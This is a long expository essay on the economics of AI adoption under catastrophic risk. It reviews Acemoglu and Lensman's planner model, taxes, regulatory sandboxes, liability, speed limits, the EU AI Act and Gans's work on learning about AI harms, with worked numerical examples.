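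Waiting another year, by contrast, forgoes only that year's gain, since the sector can still receive all the later ones. Acemoglu and Lensman show in Proposition 2 that as AI's growth rate approaches the discount rate, adoption at any given date falls to zero. At a growth rate of 3.99 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent of sectors should be using AI in year 40.

Faster growth speeds up adoption at first. AI's lead is small in the early years, so a higher growth rate greatly affects whether the sectors where AI poses the least risk gain much from using it. The adoption paths for faster and slower growth cross in about year 22, when roughly 7 per cent of sectors are using AI. Only after that should the faster-growing technology be adopted more slowly.

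The result relies heavily on harm in the very distant future. At the higher growth rate, 82 per cent of the discounted harm in a stuck sector falls more than a century after the disaster, compared with 25 per cent at the lower rate. This harm would occur only if people lived with a dangerous technology for over a hundred years without finding a way to leave it or make it safer. If every stuck sector could return to the old technology after 50 years, faster growth would mean faster adoption. In year 20, the planner would then want AI in 18 per cent of sectors at the lower growth rate and 64 per cent at the higher one.

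A small change in the discount rate has the same effect. If the rate were 5 per cent instead of 4, adoption in year 30 would be 58 per cent with the slower-growing AI and 89 per cent with the faster-growing one. Adoption would still fall to zero as AI's growth rate approached 5 per cent, but 3.8 per cent is no longer close enough for this to matter. The gap between 78 and 30 per cent therefore comes from choosing a growth rate just below the discount rate.

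The model does not work for growth rates above the discount rate. With ρ at 4 per cent, AI may add at most 2 percentage points to growth, so more than half of the McKinsey range that Acemoglu and Lensman started from lies outside their model. One solution is to assume risk aversion above 1, which gives even explosive growth a finite value. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for extinction, with a discount rate of 3 per cent, AI-driven growth of 30 per cent and risk aversion of 1.5. The planner accepts AI only if the yearly extinction risk can never rise above about 0.009 per cent, and faster growth barely changes this limit when risk aversion is above 1. Nobody seems to have worked out the equivalent case, with many sectors, for disasters that people survive.

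### When faster growth speeds adoption up

The model so far assumes that the harm in a stuck sector is at least as large as AI's output there, and that it grows in proportion to AI's quality. Acemoglu and Lensman relax each assumption in turn, and the growth result reverses each time.

Suppose first that the harm is only half of AI's quality, so D is 0.5. A sector stuck with AI after a disaster still produces half of what AI would yield without the harm, so it will do better than the old technology once AI is twice as good. If the two technologies start equal, this takes about 116 years when AI grows at 2.6 per cent and 39 years when it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth therefore shortens the period in which the sector would regret being stuck, and by Proposition 4 it always increases adoption among sectors of this kind.

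Even these sectors should not all adopt at once, because a disaster would still do them some harm for a while, and it may be worth waiting until AI's lead is larger. Acemoglu and Lensman add that when nobody knows how large the harm would be, even a small chance of large harm calls for a longer delay, however low the average harm is.

Now suppose the harm is large but fixed. In the sector with D = 3, a disaster would then cause yearly harm worth three times the sector's initial output, however good AI becomes. With rapid growth, this harm becomes small compared with what AI produces, so even a sector that stopped using AI after the disaster would eventually benefit from readopting it. The table compares the three cases, keeping the other numbers from the worked example.

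| Yearly harm after a disaster | Year to adopt, g<sub>N</sub> 2.6% | Year to adopt, g<sub>N</sub> 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times AI's quality | 35 | 48 |
| Half of AI's quality | 9 | 2 |
| Fixed at 3 times initial output | 16 | 7 |

Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption of proportional harm by arguing that many of the feared dangers of AI grow with its capabilities. This is plausible for the harm attackers can do through cyberattacks and disinformation, but better AI also helps people find security holes and detect fakes, so the net harm could grow more slowly than AI's quality or even shrink. Wage losses from mass unemployment are limited, because people can't lose more than they would have earned without AI. A planner would need to know which of these harms to expect before concluding anything from AI's growth rate.

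### If going back has a price

In the model, switching back is either free or impossible. The earlier evidence on skills and staffing suggests instead that a sector could switch back by paying a reversion cost R, which may be high. Economists have long treated ordinary investment as costly to reverse. *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (Abel and Eberly, 1996) studies a firm that can sell its equipment only for less than it paid.

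The same idea fits into the adoption rule, although Acemoglu and Lensman do not try it. Suppose that every sector can leave AI by paying R, and that it has to choose once, when the disaster strikes. It will pay if R is less than B, the loss from being stuck, and otherwise it will keep AI. Its loss is therefore the smaller of the two, and the irreversibility probability η is no longer needed:

αQ<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλ × (the smaller of R and B)

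For the sector with D = 3 in year 30, with AI growing at 2.6 per cent, the gain from a year of AI is again 0.197 years of old-technology output. The probability of a disaster that year, μλ, is 0.264 per cent. Dividing the gain by this probability gives about 75, so adopting AI is worthwhile as long as R is below about 75 years of old-technology output. Under the original rule, the same sector should wait until year 35.

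Seventy-five years of output is a huge amount to lose by going back to a method that worked before. In the earlier hospital example, the reversion cost was about four months of output. A sector that lost half of its output for ten years while it trained new people would lose about five years' worth. The original rule implies a far larger cost, because a 50% chance of losing 221 years of output is equivalent, for a risk-neutral planner, to a certain reversion cost of about 110 years.

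The next table gives the adoption date when all sectors have the same reversion cost.

| R, in years of old-technology output | Year to adopt, g<sub>N</sub> 2.6% | Year to adopt, g<sub>N</sub> 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Two of the original results no longer hold. All sectors should now adopt in the same year instead of gradually, because the planner would rather give up 50 years of output than keep AI in even the least harmful sector. Since the planner would switch every sector back, D no longer affects the decision. Faster growth also brings adoption forward at every value of R in the table, since R limits the loss while AI's advantage keeps growing. If sectors differed in R, the planner would start where R is lowest, which may not be where AI would do the least harm.

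These dates are probably too early. R may rise the longer a sector uses AI. The calculation also assumes that the harm ends as soon as a sector stops using AI, but some would continue. Stopping would not restore the trust that disinformation on a country's social media had destroyed, or undo the theft of data.

A few sectors may also be unable to switch back at all, and these can outweigh a modest R everywhere else. Suppose the D = 3 sector has an even chance of being stuck forever, as in the original example, and otherwise loses five years of output if it switches back. Adding that cost delays adoption by only a few months beyond year 35. The 40-year and 60-year paths therefore depend almost entirely on η, the chance that switching back is impossible.

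### How much a quiet year proves

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster arrives at the same rate whether one sector uses AI or all of them do. Holding back therefore cannot prevent a disaster, but it reduces the number of sectors that may be unable to switch back. If wider use also made a disaster more likely, each sector that adopted AI would endanger the others, and the planner would want to adopt more slowly. If wider use revealed harms sooner, the planner might want to adopt faster. Gans calls learning that requires no adoption "lab learning", and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, likewise place this model among those where people learn only by waiting.

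Nearly all of the planner's willingness to adopt AI by year 40 comes from four decades in which nothing went wrong. At the lower growth rate, 78 per cent of sectors should be using AI in that year, but the share would be only about 1 per cent if the planner's belief stayed at 20 per cent.

Raising the arrival rate λ from 5 to 10 per cent makes a disaster more likely at first, but it also raises adoption in year 30 from 29 to 79 per cent. If harmful AI usually causes a disaster within about ten years, 30 years without one is strong evidence that AI is harmless.

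A quiet decade would probably not justify such comfort, because the technology keeps changing. The AI in use in year 40 would be far more capable than the AI that produced the good record, and it might be dangerous in new ways. In the model, AI's quality rises every year, which increases the damage from a disaster but does not change λ.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) makes the hazard depend on capability. The catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its risk has two sources. The first is operating a model, which adds risk for as long as the model is in use, and more risk if the model is more capable. The second is moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. This risk depends on the size of the step in capability, not on how quickly developers take it.

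A planner who thought about disasters in Gan's way would be slower to relax. Years of experience with one AI would provide little evidence about the next, so the planner's belief that AI is dangerous might rise again with each large improvement. Gan also lets society reduce the danger through safety research that protects against later models. Waiting could then make AI safer as well as reveal whether it is already safe.

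### Losses larger than the economy

Risk neutrality has little effect on the planner's early choices but matters much more later. Suppose the planner follows the optimal path for AI growing at 2.6 per cent, and the disaster strikes in year 40, when 78 per cent of sectors are using AI. Half of those sectors cannot switch back. The harm they do would exceed the combined output of all sectors by about 15 per cent of what the old technology alone could have produced.

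A risk-neutral planner accepts this because the chance of a disaster in year 40 is only about 0.16 per cent. For anyone else the calculation makes little sense, since people cannot consume less than nothing. The harm need not be a loss of goods, and a society might consider the end of its democracy worse than losing a year's entire output. But a risk-averse planner would give much more weight to such an outcome and less to extra growth, and so would stop well short of 78 per cent.

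Losses this large also make it harder to assume that people would survive a disaster and be able to respond to it. Acemoglu and Lensman need that assumption because their planner holds sectors back so that they can keep using the old technology afterwards. Extinction would end output in every sector, including those that had never adopted AI. Keeping some sectors on the old technology would then protect nobody if the arrival rate of a disaster did not depend on how much AI was used.

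## Why firms adopt too fast, and what taxes and restrictions can do

No planner decides when hospitals or social media companies adopt AI. Firms do, and they consider only the part of the harm that they would bear themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman put one firm in each sector and let it keep everything the sector produces. The firm follows the planner's rule, with private damage P in place of social damage D. It uses AI when

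αQ<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη [Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (P − α)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]

In their example, P is the square root of D, so the firm in the D = 3 sector has a P of about 1.73. Suppose AI grows at 2.6 per cent. In year 30, using AI for a year gains 0.197 years of old-technology output. The planner is still waiting because its expected loss from that year is 0.292. The firm would lose only about 113 years of output if it got stuck, compared with 221 for the planner, so its expected loss is 0.149 and it is already using AI. It adopts in about year 27, eight years before the planner. If AI grows at 3.8 per cent, the firm adopts in year 33 and the planner in year 48.

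### Too early, and in the wrong order

The next table shows the share of sectors using AI when firms choose, and the share the planner would want, if no disaster has happened.

| Year | Planner, g<sub>N</sub> 2.6% | Firms, g<sub>N</sub> 2.6% | Planner, g<sub>N</sub> 3.8% | Firms, g<sub>N</sub> 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | all | 30% | 97% |
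| 50 | all | all | 58% | all |

Firms and the planner start adopting AI at the same time, because the firm in the least harmful sector bears all the damage it does (D = 1). Firms soon adopt faster than the planner would. The most harmful sector does five times as much damage as the least harmful one, but its firm bears only 2.2 times as much, so firms in dangerous sectors adopt soon after the others. At the lower growth rate, every firm has adopted AI by year 31, while the planner would take until year 43.

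Real firms would probably be less careful than the firms in this model. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that P is never below α, so a firm stuck with AI after a disaster loses at least its entire output. Suppose the firm in the D = 3 sector bore harm equal to only half of AI's quality (P = 0.5). It would adopt in year 9 if AI grew at 2.6 per cent, and in year 2 at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth makes the planner adopt later and this firm adopt earlier, so the gap between them widens from 26 years to 46.

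A firm that bore even less of the harm might not revert after a disaster, even if reverting were free. With P at 0.1 and a disaster in year 30, the firm would keep 1.08 a year by staying with AI, compared with 1 under the old technology, while society would suffer 3.6 of harm a year. Low reversion costs therefore protect society only if firms have a reason to revert. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out taxes levied after a disaster because firms in their model already stop using AI wherever they can. Such a tax would only punish firms that cannot stop, and a government might not carry out its threat to impose it. With a small P, however, the tax would be needed to make firms stop.

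Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose two sectors, hospitals and social media platforms, are the same size. Hospitals using AI would do moderate harm and bear most of it themselves, through lawsuits and lost patients. Platforms using AI would do more harm, but nearly all of it would fall on other people. With AI growing at 2.6 per cent and the other numbers unchanged, the adoption dates are as follows.

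| Sector | D | P | Firm adopts | Planner adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 2 | 1.8 | year 27 | year 29 |
| Social media | 4 | 1.2 | year 21 | year 40 |

The planner would want hospitals to adopt AI first, 11 years before the platforms, but without intervention the platforms adopt first. Counting the sectors that use AI would not reveal this error, because the total could match the planner's even if the wrong sectors had adopted.

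### A tax on using AI

A tax can correct the timing by making up the difference between the planner's expected loss and the firm's. Both include the same lost output from the old technology, so that part cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and only the harm that falls on others remains:

tax = μλη (D − P)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)

In year 30, the tax on the D = 3 sector is 0.292 − 0.149 = 0.143, or about 12 per cent of what the sector would produce with AI. The tax raises the firm's expected cost from 0.149 to 0.292, which is more than its gain of 0.197, so the firm waits, as the planner would. The firm pays the tax for each year it uses AI before a disaster, but a single payment on adoption could have the same effect.

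The tax rises as AI's quality improves and falls as the belief μ falls, so it grows at a yearly rate of g<sub>N</sub> − λ(1 − μ). In the example, the tax starts at 45 per cent of AI output and falls from the first day, because its initial growth rate is 2.6 − 5 × 0.8 = −1.4 per cent a year.

The tax would rise at first if people were more worried about a fast-growing AI. With an initial belief of 30 per cent and AI growing at 3.8 per cent, it would rise for about six years, until the belief fell to 24 per cent, and then decline. It would eventually fall to zero only if λ were greater than g<sub>N</sub> (Proposition 7). If a harmful AI took 50 years on average to cause a disaster, λ would be 2 per cent, so confidence would grow more slowly than AI improved and the tax would keep rising for ever.

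### One tax for every sector, or a dated restriction

Setting a separate tax for each sector requires knowing how much harm AI would do there, how much of that harm the firm would bear, and how likely the sector is to be stuck. A single tax for all sectors requires less information. It works perfectly if private damage rises with social damage, as in the square-root example, because firms then adopt in the right order and only need to be slowed down. The government sets the tax at the level needed for the sector the planner would be admitting at the time. The tax is about 1 per cent of AI output in year 20, 6.5 per cent in year 30 and 12 per cent in year 40. It rises because AI does more harm in each successive sector, even though the tax needed for any given sector falls over time.

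No single tax can make hospitals adopt before social media platforms. Both pay the same rate, so the platforms, which bear less harm, are always willing to adopt first (Proposition 8). A tax high enough to stop platforms from adopting before year 40 would stop hospitals too. In their *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the order in which sectors are willing to adopt is the exact reverse of the best order, the best single tax prevents all adoption until a certain date and then allows every sector to adopt. In the example, that date is year 35, so hospitals adopt six years too late and platforms five years too early.

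Acemoglu and Lensman propose a *regulatory sandbox* for such cases. Firms in sectors below a chosen level of harm may use AI freely, while the government bars other sectors from using it until a fixed date. In the example, hospitals could adopt AI whenever they chose, while social media platforms would have to wait until year 40. Hospitals would still adopt two years early, but a tax of about 2 per cent of their AI output would correct that.

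As long as every firm bears less than the full harm, some sandbox improves on having no regulation (Proposition 9). When the first of the restricted firms is about to adopt, its gain only just covers its own expected loss, so society as a whole would lose. A short delay therefore helps, but a long one may not, because it also holds back sectors that should by then be using AI. The regulator still has to know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous, but does not need to know P.

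### Making firms pay afterwards

Liability would raise P towards D by making firms pay for harm after it happens, so the regulator would not have to estimate the harm in advance. But a firm cannot pay more than it has. In the D = 3 sector, a disaster causes yearly harm worth three times what the firm produces with AI. A firm with no other assets would go bankrupt, so its P is effectively 1 whatever the law demands. It would adopt in about year 18, as would every other firm with no assets beyond its output.

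Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, nevertheless finds that liability does better than bans or taxes in many cases. His model has two competing kinds of AI, either of which may prove harmful once firms use it. The worst policy is a ban on further research into the harmful kind, because firms keep using the version they have. A ban on its use is better, and a tax equal to the harm is at least as good as a ban on use. Suppose the present version produces 10 and causes 15 in harm, while an improved version would produce 20 and cause the same harm. A tax of 15 keeps the present version off the market but leaves developers a reason to work on the improved one, which would be worth a net 5 to society, while a permanent ban on use removes that reason.

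The tax has this advantage only if the harm stays fixed. If harm grows in proportion to quality, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the improved version would cause harm of 30 and would not be worth having. In Gans's comparison, liability has another advantage over the tax, because his regulator can tax only a kind of AI already known to be harmful. Firms that expect to pay for any harm also consider the possible dangers of the other kind. They do so to some extent even though Gans caps what they can pay.

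In Gans's model, firms and the regulator agree about how likely harm is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also favored liability, concluding that it comes close to the best outcome when combined with compulsory testing, provided tests are cheap. But in a rewritten version with the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and find that liability then fails.

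Suppose an AI product would earn its developer 10 but might do 150 of harm to other people. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent and the developer puts it at 2 per cent. Under full liability, the developer expects to pay 3 and releases the product. By the regulator's estimate, the expected harm is 15, so the release has an expected net loss to society of 5. The developer makes the wrong choice by that estimate even if it could pay for all the harm, because it thinks harm is less likely than the regulator does.

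A tax of 15 paid in advance would stop the release, since the amount doesn't depend on what the developer believes. But the developer may still run a trial on too many people, because a developer that expects good results values the trial more highly than the regulator does. If the information from a trial grows with the square root of the number of users, a developer whose estimate of the ratio of benefit to cost is twice the regulator's will want four times as many users in the trial. The regulator could correct the tax for this if it knew how optimistic the developer was. However, more optimistic developers would owe more tax, so they would all understate their optimism.

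Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator decide directly whether to permit immediate release or require a trial on a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve the product or withdraw it. In the example, suppose a trial on 1 per cent of users establishes whether the product is harmful. The trial has an expected cost of 0.05, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the product can go on sale and earn 10. Testing first is therefore worth 8.95, compared with −5 for immediate release in the first period and 0 for never releasing the product.

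Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the regulator's own estimate of the risk, so the policy is optimal only by that estimate. If the optimistic developer is right, the trial causes a needless delay. The policy also depends on whether the product can be withdrawn afterwards, which is easier after a limited trial because few users have built their work around it. Developers sometimes run such trials by choice, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In their model, a developer does this only if it would suffer some of the harm itself.

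### When the firm knows more than the regulator

A regulator may not know what a developer has learned about its technology, or even whether there is anything to learn. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer may be learning. That policy is a fixed fee for starting research, no further tax as the research proceeds, and a hard limit on how far it may go.

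If the regulator charges nothing extra below the limit, the developer remains free to respond to bad news. The developer is always keener to continue than the regulator, so whenever it wants to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The limit is for cases where the developer wants to continue but the regulator would want it to stop. For example, the regulator might want to stop whenever the chance of harm is above 5 per cent, while the developer would continue until it reached 20 per cent. A developer that puts the chance at 15 per cent will then continue, even though the regulator would end the work if it had the same information. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research cannot rule this out. In the worst case, each stage without an accident leaves the developer just confident enough to go on, and the possible loss to society has no upper bound.

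In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo replace the fixed limit with a schedule. The regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in control and had only its own information, then makes this path the maximum for the firm. The firm may go more slowly if it learns something worrying. As the regulator learns more, it revises the rest of the schedule.

They prove that this schedule gives the best guarantee against both unknown learning and unknown preferences if the firm gains relatively more than society from good outcomes or loses relatively less from bad ones. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. This matters because a firm that expects a rule to change may rush ahead or hold back to influence the next one.

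The drawback of such a guarantee is that a firm that has privately established that its AI is safe must still obey the limit until the regulator reaches the same view. A limit on only the total number of sectors using AI could also let sectors adopt in the wrong order. For example, a limit set at the planner's 29 per cent in year 30 might allow AI in social media but not in hospitals, so the regulator would need a separate limit for each sector.

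### When a firm turns down better AI

Firms can also be cautious without regulation. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, describes a firm that turns down a more capable AI because a cyberattack could damage the firm itself. A more capable system is more useful, but firms often give it more authority and access to more data, so an attacker who takes control of it can do more damage. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more access than the agents needed.

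The firm chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. Choi compares an old system of capability 0.5 with a new one of capability 2, and scales the cost of an attack using IBM's figures for data breaches. In health care, the average breach costs $9.77 million, twice the global average. The old system is worth 1.13 to the firm there and the new one only 0.50, so the firm keeps the old one. In retail, where breaches cost much less, the new system is worth 3.42 and the old one 2.30, so the firm upgrades.

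The effect reverses at high levels of capability, because the benefit rises in proportion to capability while the burden of security rises only with its square root. With Choi's illustrative numbers, the health-care firm would switch once the new system's capability exceeded 4.5, nine times that of the old one. It could switch sooner if it restricted what the AI can access. Nobody has measured how much access firms give to more capable systems.

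The health-care firm is cautious because P is high, but regulation is still needed. When an attacker breaks into a firm's AI, customers and business partners also suffer losses, which the firm ignores. In Choi's financial-services example, where outsiders lose as much as the firm does, the firm chooses a deployment level of 1.84. A regulator that could limit deployment but not require more spending on security would set it at 0.26.

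### Rivals and other countries

A firm may adopt AI to win its rivals' customers or to avoid losing its own. Choi concedes in a footnote that this competition may push firms to adopt a system they would reject if they had no rivals, but leaves it out of the model. Acemoglu and Lensman also leave it out, since each sector in their model has only one firm.

This can make an otherwise correct tax too low. In year 30, the firm in the D = 3 sector gains 0.197 from AI and faces a total cost of 0.292 with the tax, so it waits. Suppose instead that several identical firms share the sector, and adopting AI brings each one an extra 0.1 in business, either by taking customers from rivals that have not adopted or by not losing them to rivals that have. Each firm's gain rises to 0.297, so it adopts. Society gains nothing from the extra business, because it only shifts customers between firms. The tax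 would have to rise from 0.143 to 0.243, or about 20 per cent of AI output, and the regulator would need to know how much business was at stake.

A dated restriction avoids this problem because it also stops a firm's rivals. Firms might welcome it if each would prefer to wait but would lose customers by waiting alone. Rivalry therefore strengthens the case for the sandbox and the speed limit over the tax. It also makes enforcement more important, since a firm that evades the restriction gains customers from those that obey.

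Competition affects research as well as adoption. Gans cites work by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus showing that researchers who race to be first put too much effort into quick wins and too little into other lines of research. Rules about which sectors may use AI don't directly address this problem.

Governments can face the same temptation as firms. Suppose a third of the harm in the D = 3 sector would fall on people abroad. A government that counted only the harm at home would set D at 2 and allow adoption in year 29, six years before a planner for the whole world would. It might allow adoption even earlier if it feared losing business to countries with looser rules. No world authority can tax it for the harm abroad. Guerreiro and colleagues point to work by Chen Lian and Andreas Schaab on how competition between countries shapes AI regulation.

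However, a country can sometimes benefit from holding back even if others do not. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, restraint helps because fewer sectors are stuck with AI after a disaster. This benefit is much smaller if the harm crosses borders, as it would with cyberattacks launched from countries that had adopted AI more widely.

### The European Union's risk classes

Acemoglu and Lensman see support for their sandbox in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which sorted AI systems by the danger of their intended use. The 2024 Act keeps this approach. It bans a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets detailed rules for high-risk uses, including some in critical infrastructure, recruitment and law enforcement. It requires transparency for some other uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and places few or no requirements on most of the rest.

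Unlike the restricted part of the sandbox, the high-risk class lets firms use AI as soon as they meet certain duties, which include managing risks and providing for human oversight. These duties therefore work more like a tax that varies by sector than like a temporary ban. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment in force since July postpones them to December 2027 and August 2028. Acemoglu and Lensman would restrict dangerous sectors first and lift the restrictions as evidence of safety built up, whereas the EU is leaving high-risk uses without these duties until those dates.

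The classes also give little direct weight to how hard it would be to stop using AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the tax is proportional to both the harm that falls on others and η, the chance that a sector gets stuck with AI. If two sectors would do the same damage, but one has an 80 per cent chance of getting stuck and the other 20 per cent, the first needs four times the tax. A use that seems only moderately dangerous could therefore deserve strict treatment if firms could not give it up.

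In the Act, by contrast, a "sandbox" is a controlled environment in which firms can develop and test AI systems under supervision before selling them. Article 57 requires member states to provide these environments. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar schemes since Britain introduced the first in 2015. These schemes are closer to the trials that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, except that firms choose whether to take part. Under the recommended policy, the regulator could require a trial and refuse release if the results were bad.

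## Whether harms are discovered by waiting or by using AI

A compulsory trial is useful only if a limited number of users can bring AI's harms to light. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner doesn't need trials, because in their model evidence of harm arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses AI. Gans thinks this assumption is wrong for many of the harms that people worry about. In his 2025 *Economic Policy* paper on learning about harms, he assumes instead that people discover AI's harms only by using it, and are more likely to discover them the more they use it, so they would learn nothing about the harms during a pause.

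### A model with two periods

The planner chooses what share of the economy uses AI in the first period, then chooses again in the second. Full use brings a benefit b in each period. The planner believes that AI is harmful with probability μ, in which case full use also does damage d. Using AI in half of the economy brings half the benefit and half the damage. Gans assumes that d is larger than b, so nobody would knowingly use a harmful AI. The planner discounts second-period benefits and damage by a factor β, which Gans writes as δ.

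If AI is harmful and a share x of the economy uses it in the first period, evidence of the harm appears before the second period with probability x. Full use therefore shows for certain whether AI is harmful, and half use gives a 50% chance of discovering the harm if it exists. If no evidence appears, the believed probability that AI is harmful falls, as it does in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but here it falls further the more widely people have used AI.

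In the examples that follow, b is 1, d is 3 and β is 0.9. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, this β means that each period lasts between two and three years. A planner who could never learn anything would compare a benefit of 1 with expected damage of 3μ, and would use AI if μ was below one third. Gans calls a planner optimistic if μ is below one third and pessimistic if it is above.

### If the planner can stop

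Suppose a pessimistic planner believes there is a 40 per cent chance that AI is harmful, and can stop using it at no cost. Full use in the first period brings a benefit of 1 and expected damage of 1.2, an expected loss of 0.2. By the second period the planner will know whether AI is harmful, and will stop if it is. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is harmless, in which case the planner gains another 1, so the expected gain is worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, today. The whole plan is worth 0.34, while never using AI is worth nothing.

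More generally, full use pays if b − μd + β(1 − μ)b is above zero, which means that

μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

This limit is 1.9/3.9, or 0.49, so the chance to learn raises the highest acceptable belief from 33 to 49 per cent. Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 0.90, but the preceding line of algebra leads to a plus. A belief of 60 per cent would fall below the 0.90 limit, yet full use at that belief has an expected loss of 0.44.

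Using AI in only part of the economy is worse than using it everywhere. If the planner with a belief of 40 per cent uses it in a quarter of the economy and sees no harm, the belief falls to 33 per cent, which leaves the planner indifferent about continuing. The experiment is therefore worth −0.05, because what the planner learns has no value. Using AI in half of the economy is worth 0.08, far less than the 0.34 from full use.

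### If the planner cannot stop

Now suppose that any part of the economy that adopts AI has to keep it, so that when evidence of harm appears, the planner can only stop further adoption. If a share x of the economy uses AI, the chance of discovering a real danger is also x, and the discovery protects only the remaining share, 1 − x. The value of learning then depends on the product x(1 − x). This is small when little of the economy uses AI, because the planner is unlikely to discover the danger, and also when almost all of it does, because little is left to protect. It is largest when half of the economy uses AI.

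As long as a quiet first period would persuade the planner to expand, the plan is worth

(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is what the planner would expect from using AI in a share x of the economy now and everywhere later, whatever happened. The second part is the value of learning. The total is highest at

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2βμ(d − b))

An optimistic planner therefore uses AI in more than half of the economy, and a pessimistic one in less than half. If the planner puts the probability of harm at 30 per cent, the best share is 59 per cent. The best share reaches 100 per cent when that probability is 21 per cent or lower.

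A pessimistic planner also has to check that the best experiment is better than doing nothing. With a belief of 35 per cent, using AI in 46 per cent of the economy is worth 0.09. When the belief reaches about 37.5 per cent, the best experiment is worth nothing, so adoption drops abruptly from 41 per cent of the economy to zero.

The manuscript's formula gives a share of 58 per cent at a belief of one third, where the correct answer is 50 per cent. Gans also sets the cutoff for experiments too high, at a belief of 42 per cent, the highest at which the planner would still expand after good news. At 40 per cent, even the best experiment has an expected loss of 0.09.

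### Learning without using AI

Lab learning, as Gans calls it, can come from laboratory tests or simply with time. It reveals a real danger before the second period with probability q (Gans uses λ). Because q does not depend on how widely people use AI, the planner has no reason to adopt AI in order to learn.

If stopping is free, lab learning does not affect the planner's choice in the first period. The planner uses AI at once if μ is below one third and otherwise waits for the results. If stopping is impossible, lab learning gives an optimistic planner a reason to wait, which is the option value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described. With a belief of 30 per cent, using AI in the first period has an expected gain of 0.1. But if q is one half, there is a 15 per cent chance that the lab will find harm, and the planner would then be unable to avoid a loss of 2 in the second period. The expected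 loss is 0.27 in present value, which exceeds the gain of 0.1, so the planner should wait.

Gans summarises the effect of learning on first-period adoption in a table, comparing each case with a planner who never learns anything.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

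These entries describe the planner's incentives, which do not always change what the planner does. An optimistic planner who can stop would use AI everywhere even without learning, so a stronger incentive has no effect. The next table gives the share of the economy that should use AI in the first period when q is one half.

| Belief μ | No learning | By use, reversible | By use, irreversible | Lab, reversible | Lab, irreversible |
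|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | all | all | all | all | all |
| 25% | all | all | 78% | all | all |
| 30% | all | all | 59% | all | none |
| 35% | none | all | 46% | none | none |
| 40% | none | all | none | none | none |
| 50% | none | none | none | none | none |

The case for adopting AI to learn about it is therefore much narrower when adoption is irreversible. Learning then changes a pessimistic planner's decision only for beliefs between 33 and 37.5 per cent, compared with 33 to 49 per cent when the planner can stop. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of the paper, goes too far in claiming there is no reason to delay when people can learn only from real use. Even an optimistic planner has a reason to delay if adoption is irreversible and μ is above 21 per cent.

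Gans does not try to rank the two kinds of learning, but his model shows how good a laboratory would have to be to match learning by use. With a belief of 35 per cent and free stopping, learning by use is worth 0.54, and waiting for the lab is worth as much only if the lab has at least a 92 per cent chance of finding a real danger. When adoption is irreversible, learning by use is worth 0.09, and a lab with a 21 per cent chance does equally well. Fairly poor tests can therefore be better than learning by use when adoption cannot be reversed.

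### What a small trial can reveal

Laboratory tests work best when AI behaves in the outside world much as it did in the test. Gans cites drugs, medical treatments and building codes, where testing before release is already normal. He expects tests to be less reliable when the outcome depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless at first but change behaviour once widely used. An early test could also keep a useful technology out of schools, because generative AI may disrupt assessment and discourage students at first but later give them new, personalised ways to learn.

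Gans's model probably underrates small trials, the stage between the laboratory and full use. In the model, a trial on 5 per cent of the economy has only a 5 per cent chance of finding a real danger. If such a trial found every danger, a planner with a belief of 40 per cent who could stop would value it at 0.53, compared with 0.34 for full use. Even if adoption were irreversible, the trial would be worth 0.49, because only 5 per cent of the economy could get stuck, and it would be worth running at any belief up to 83 per cent.

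How widely AI must be used before a harm is discovered depends on the harm. The model by Guerreiro and colleagues covers cases ranging from those where a tiny sample of users is enough to produce information to those where only release to the whole population is certain to do so. A trial with a few hundred patients might reveal that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice. But no small trial would show what happens to wages when most employers replace staff with AI, or to an election when every campaign uses it.

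In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper commentary, Gans (2024) nevertheless recommends small-scale experiments and reforms that would make adoption easier to reverse. Such experiments make sense only if they reveal far more than his formal model allows. The advice to make adoption more reversible follows directly from the model, in which being able to stop raises the highest belief at which a pessimist should use AI from 37.5 to 49 per cent.

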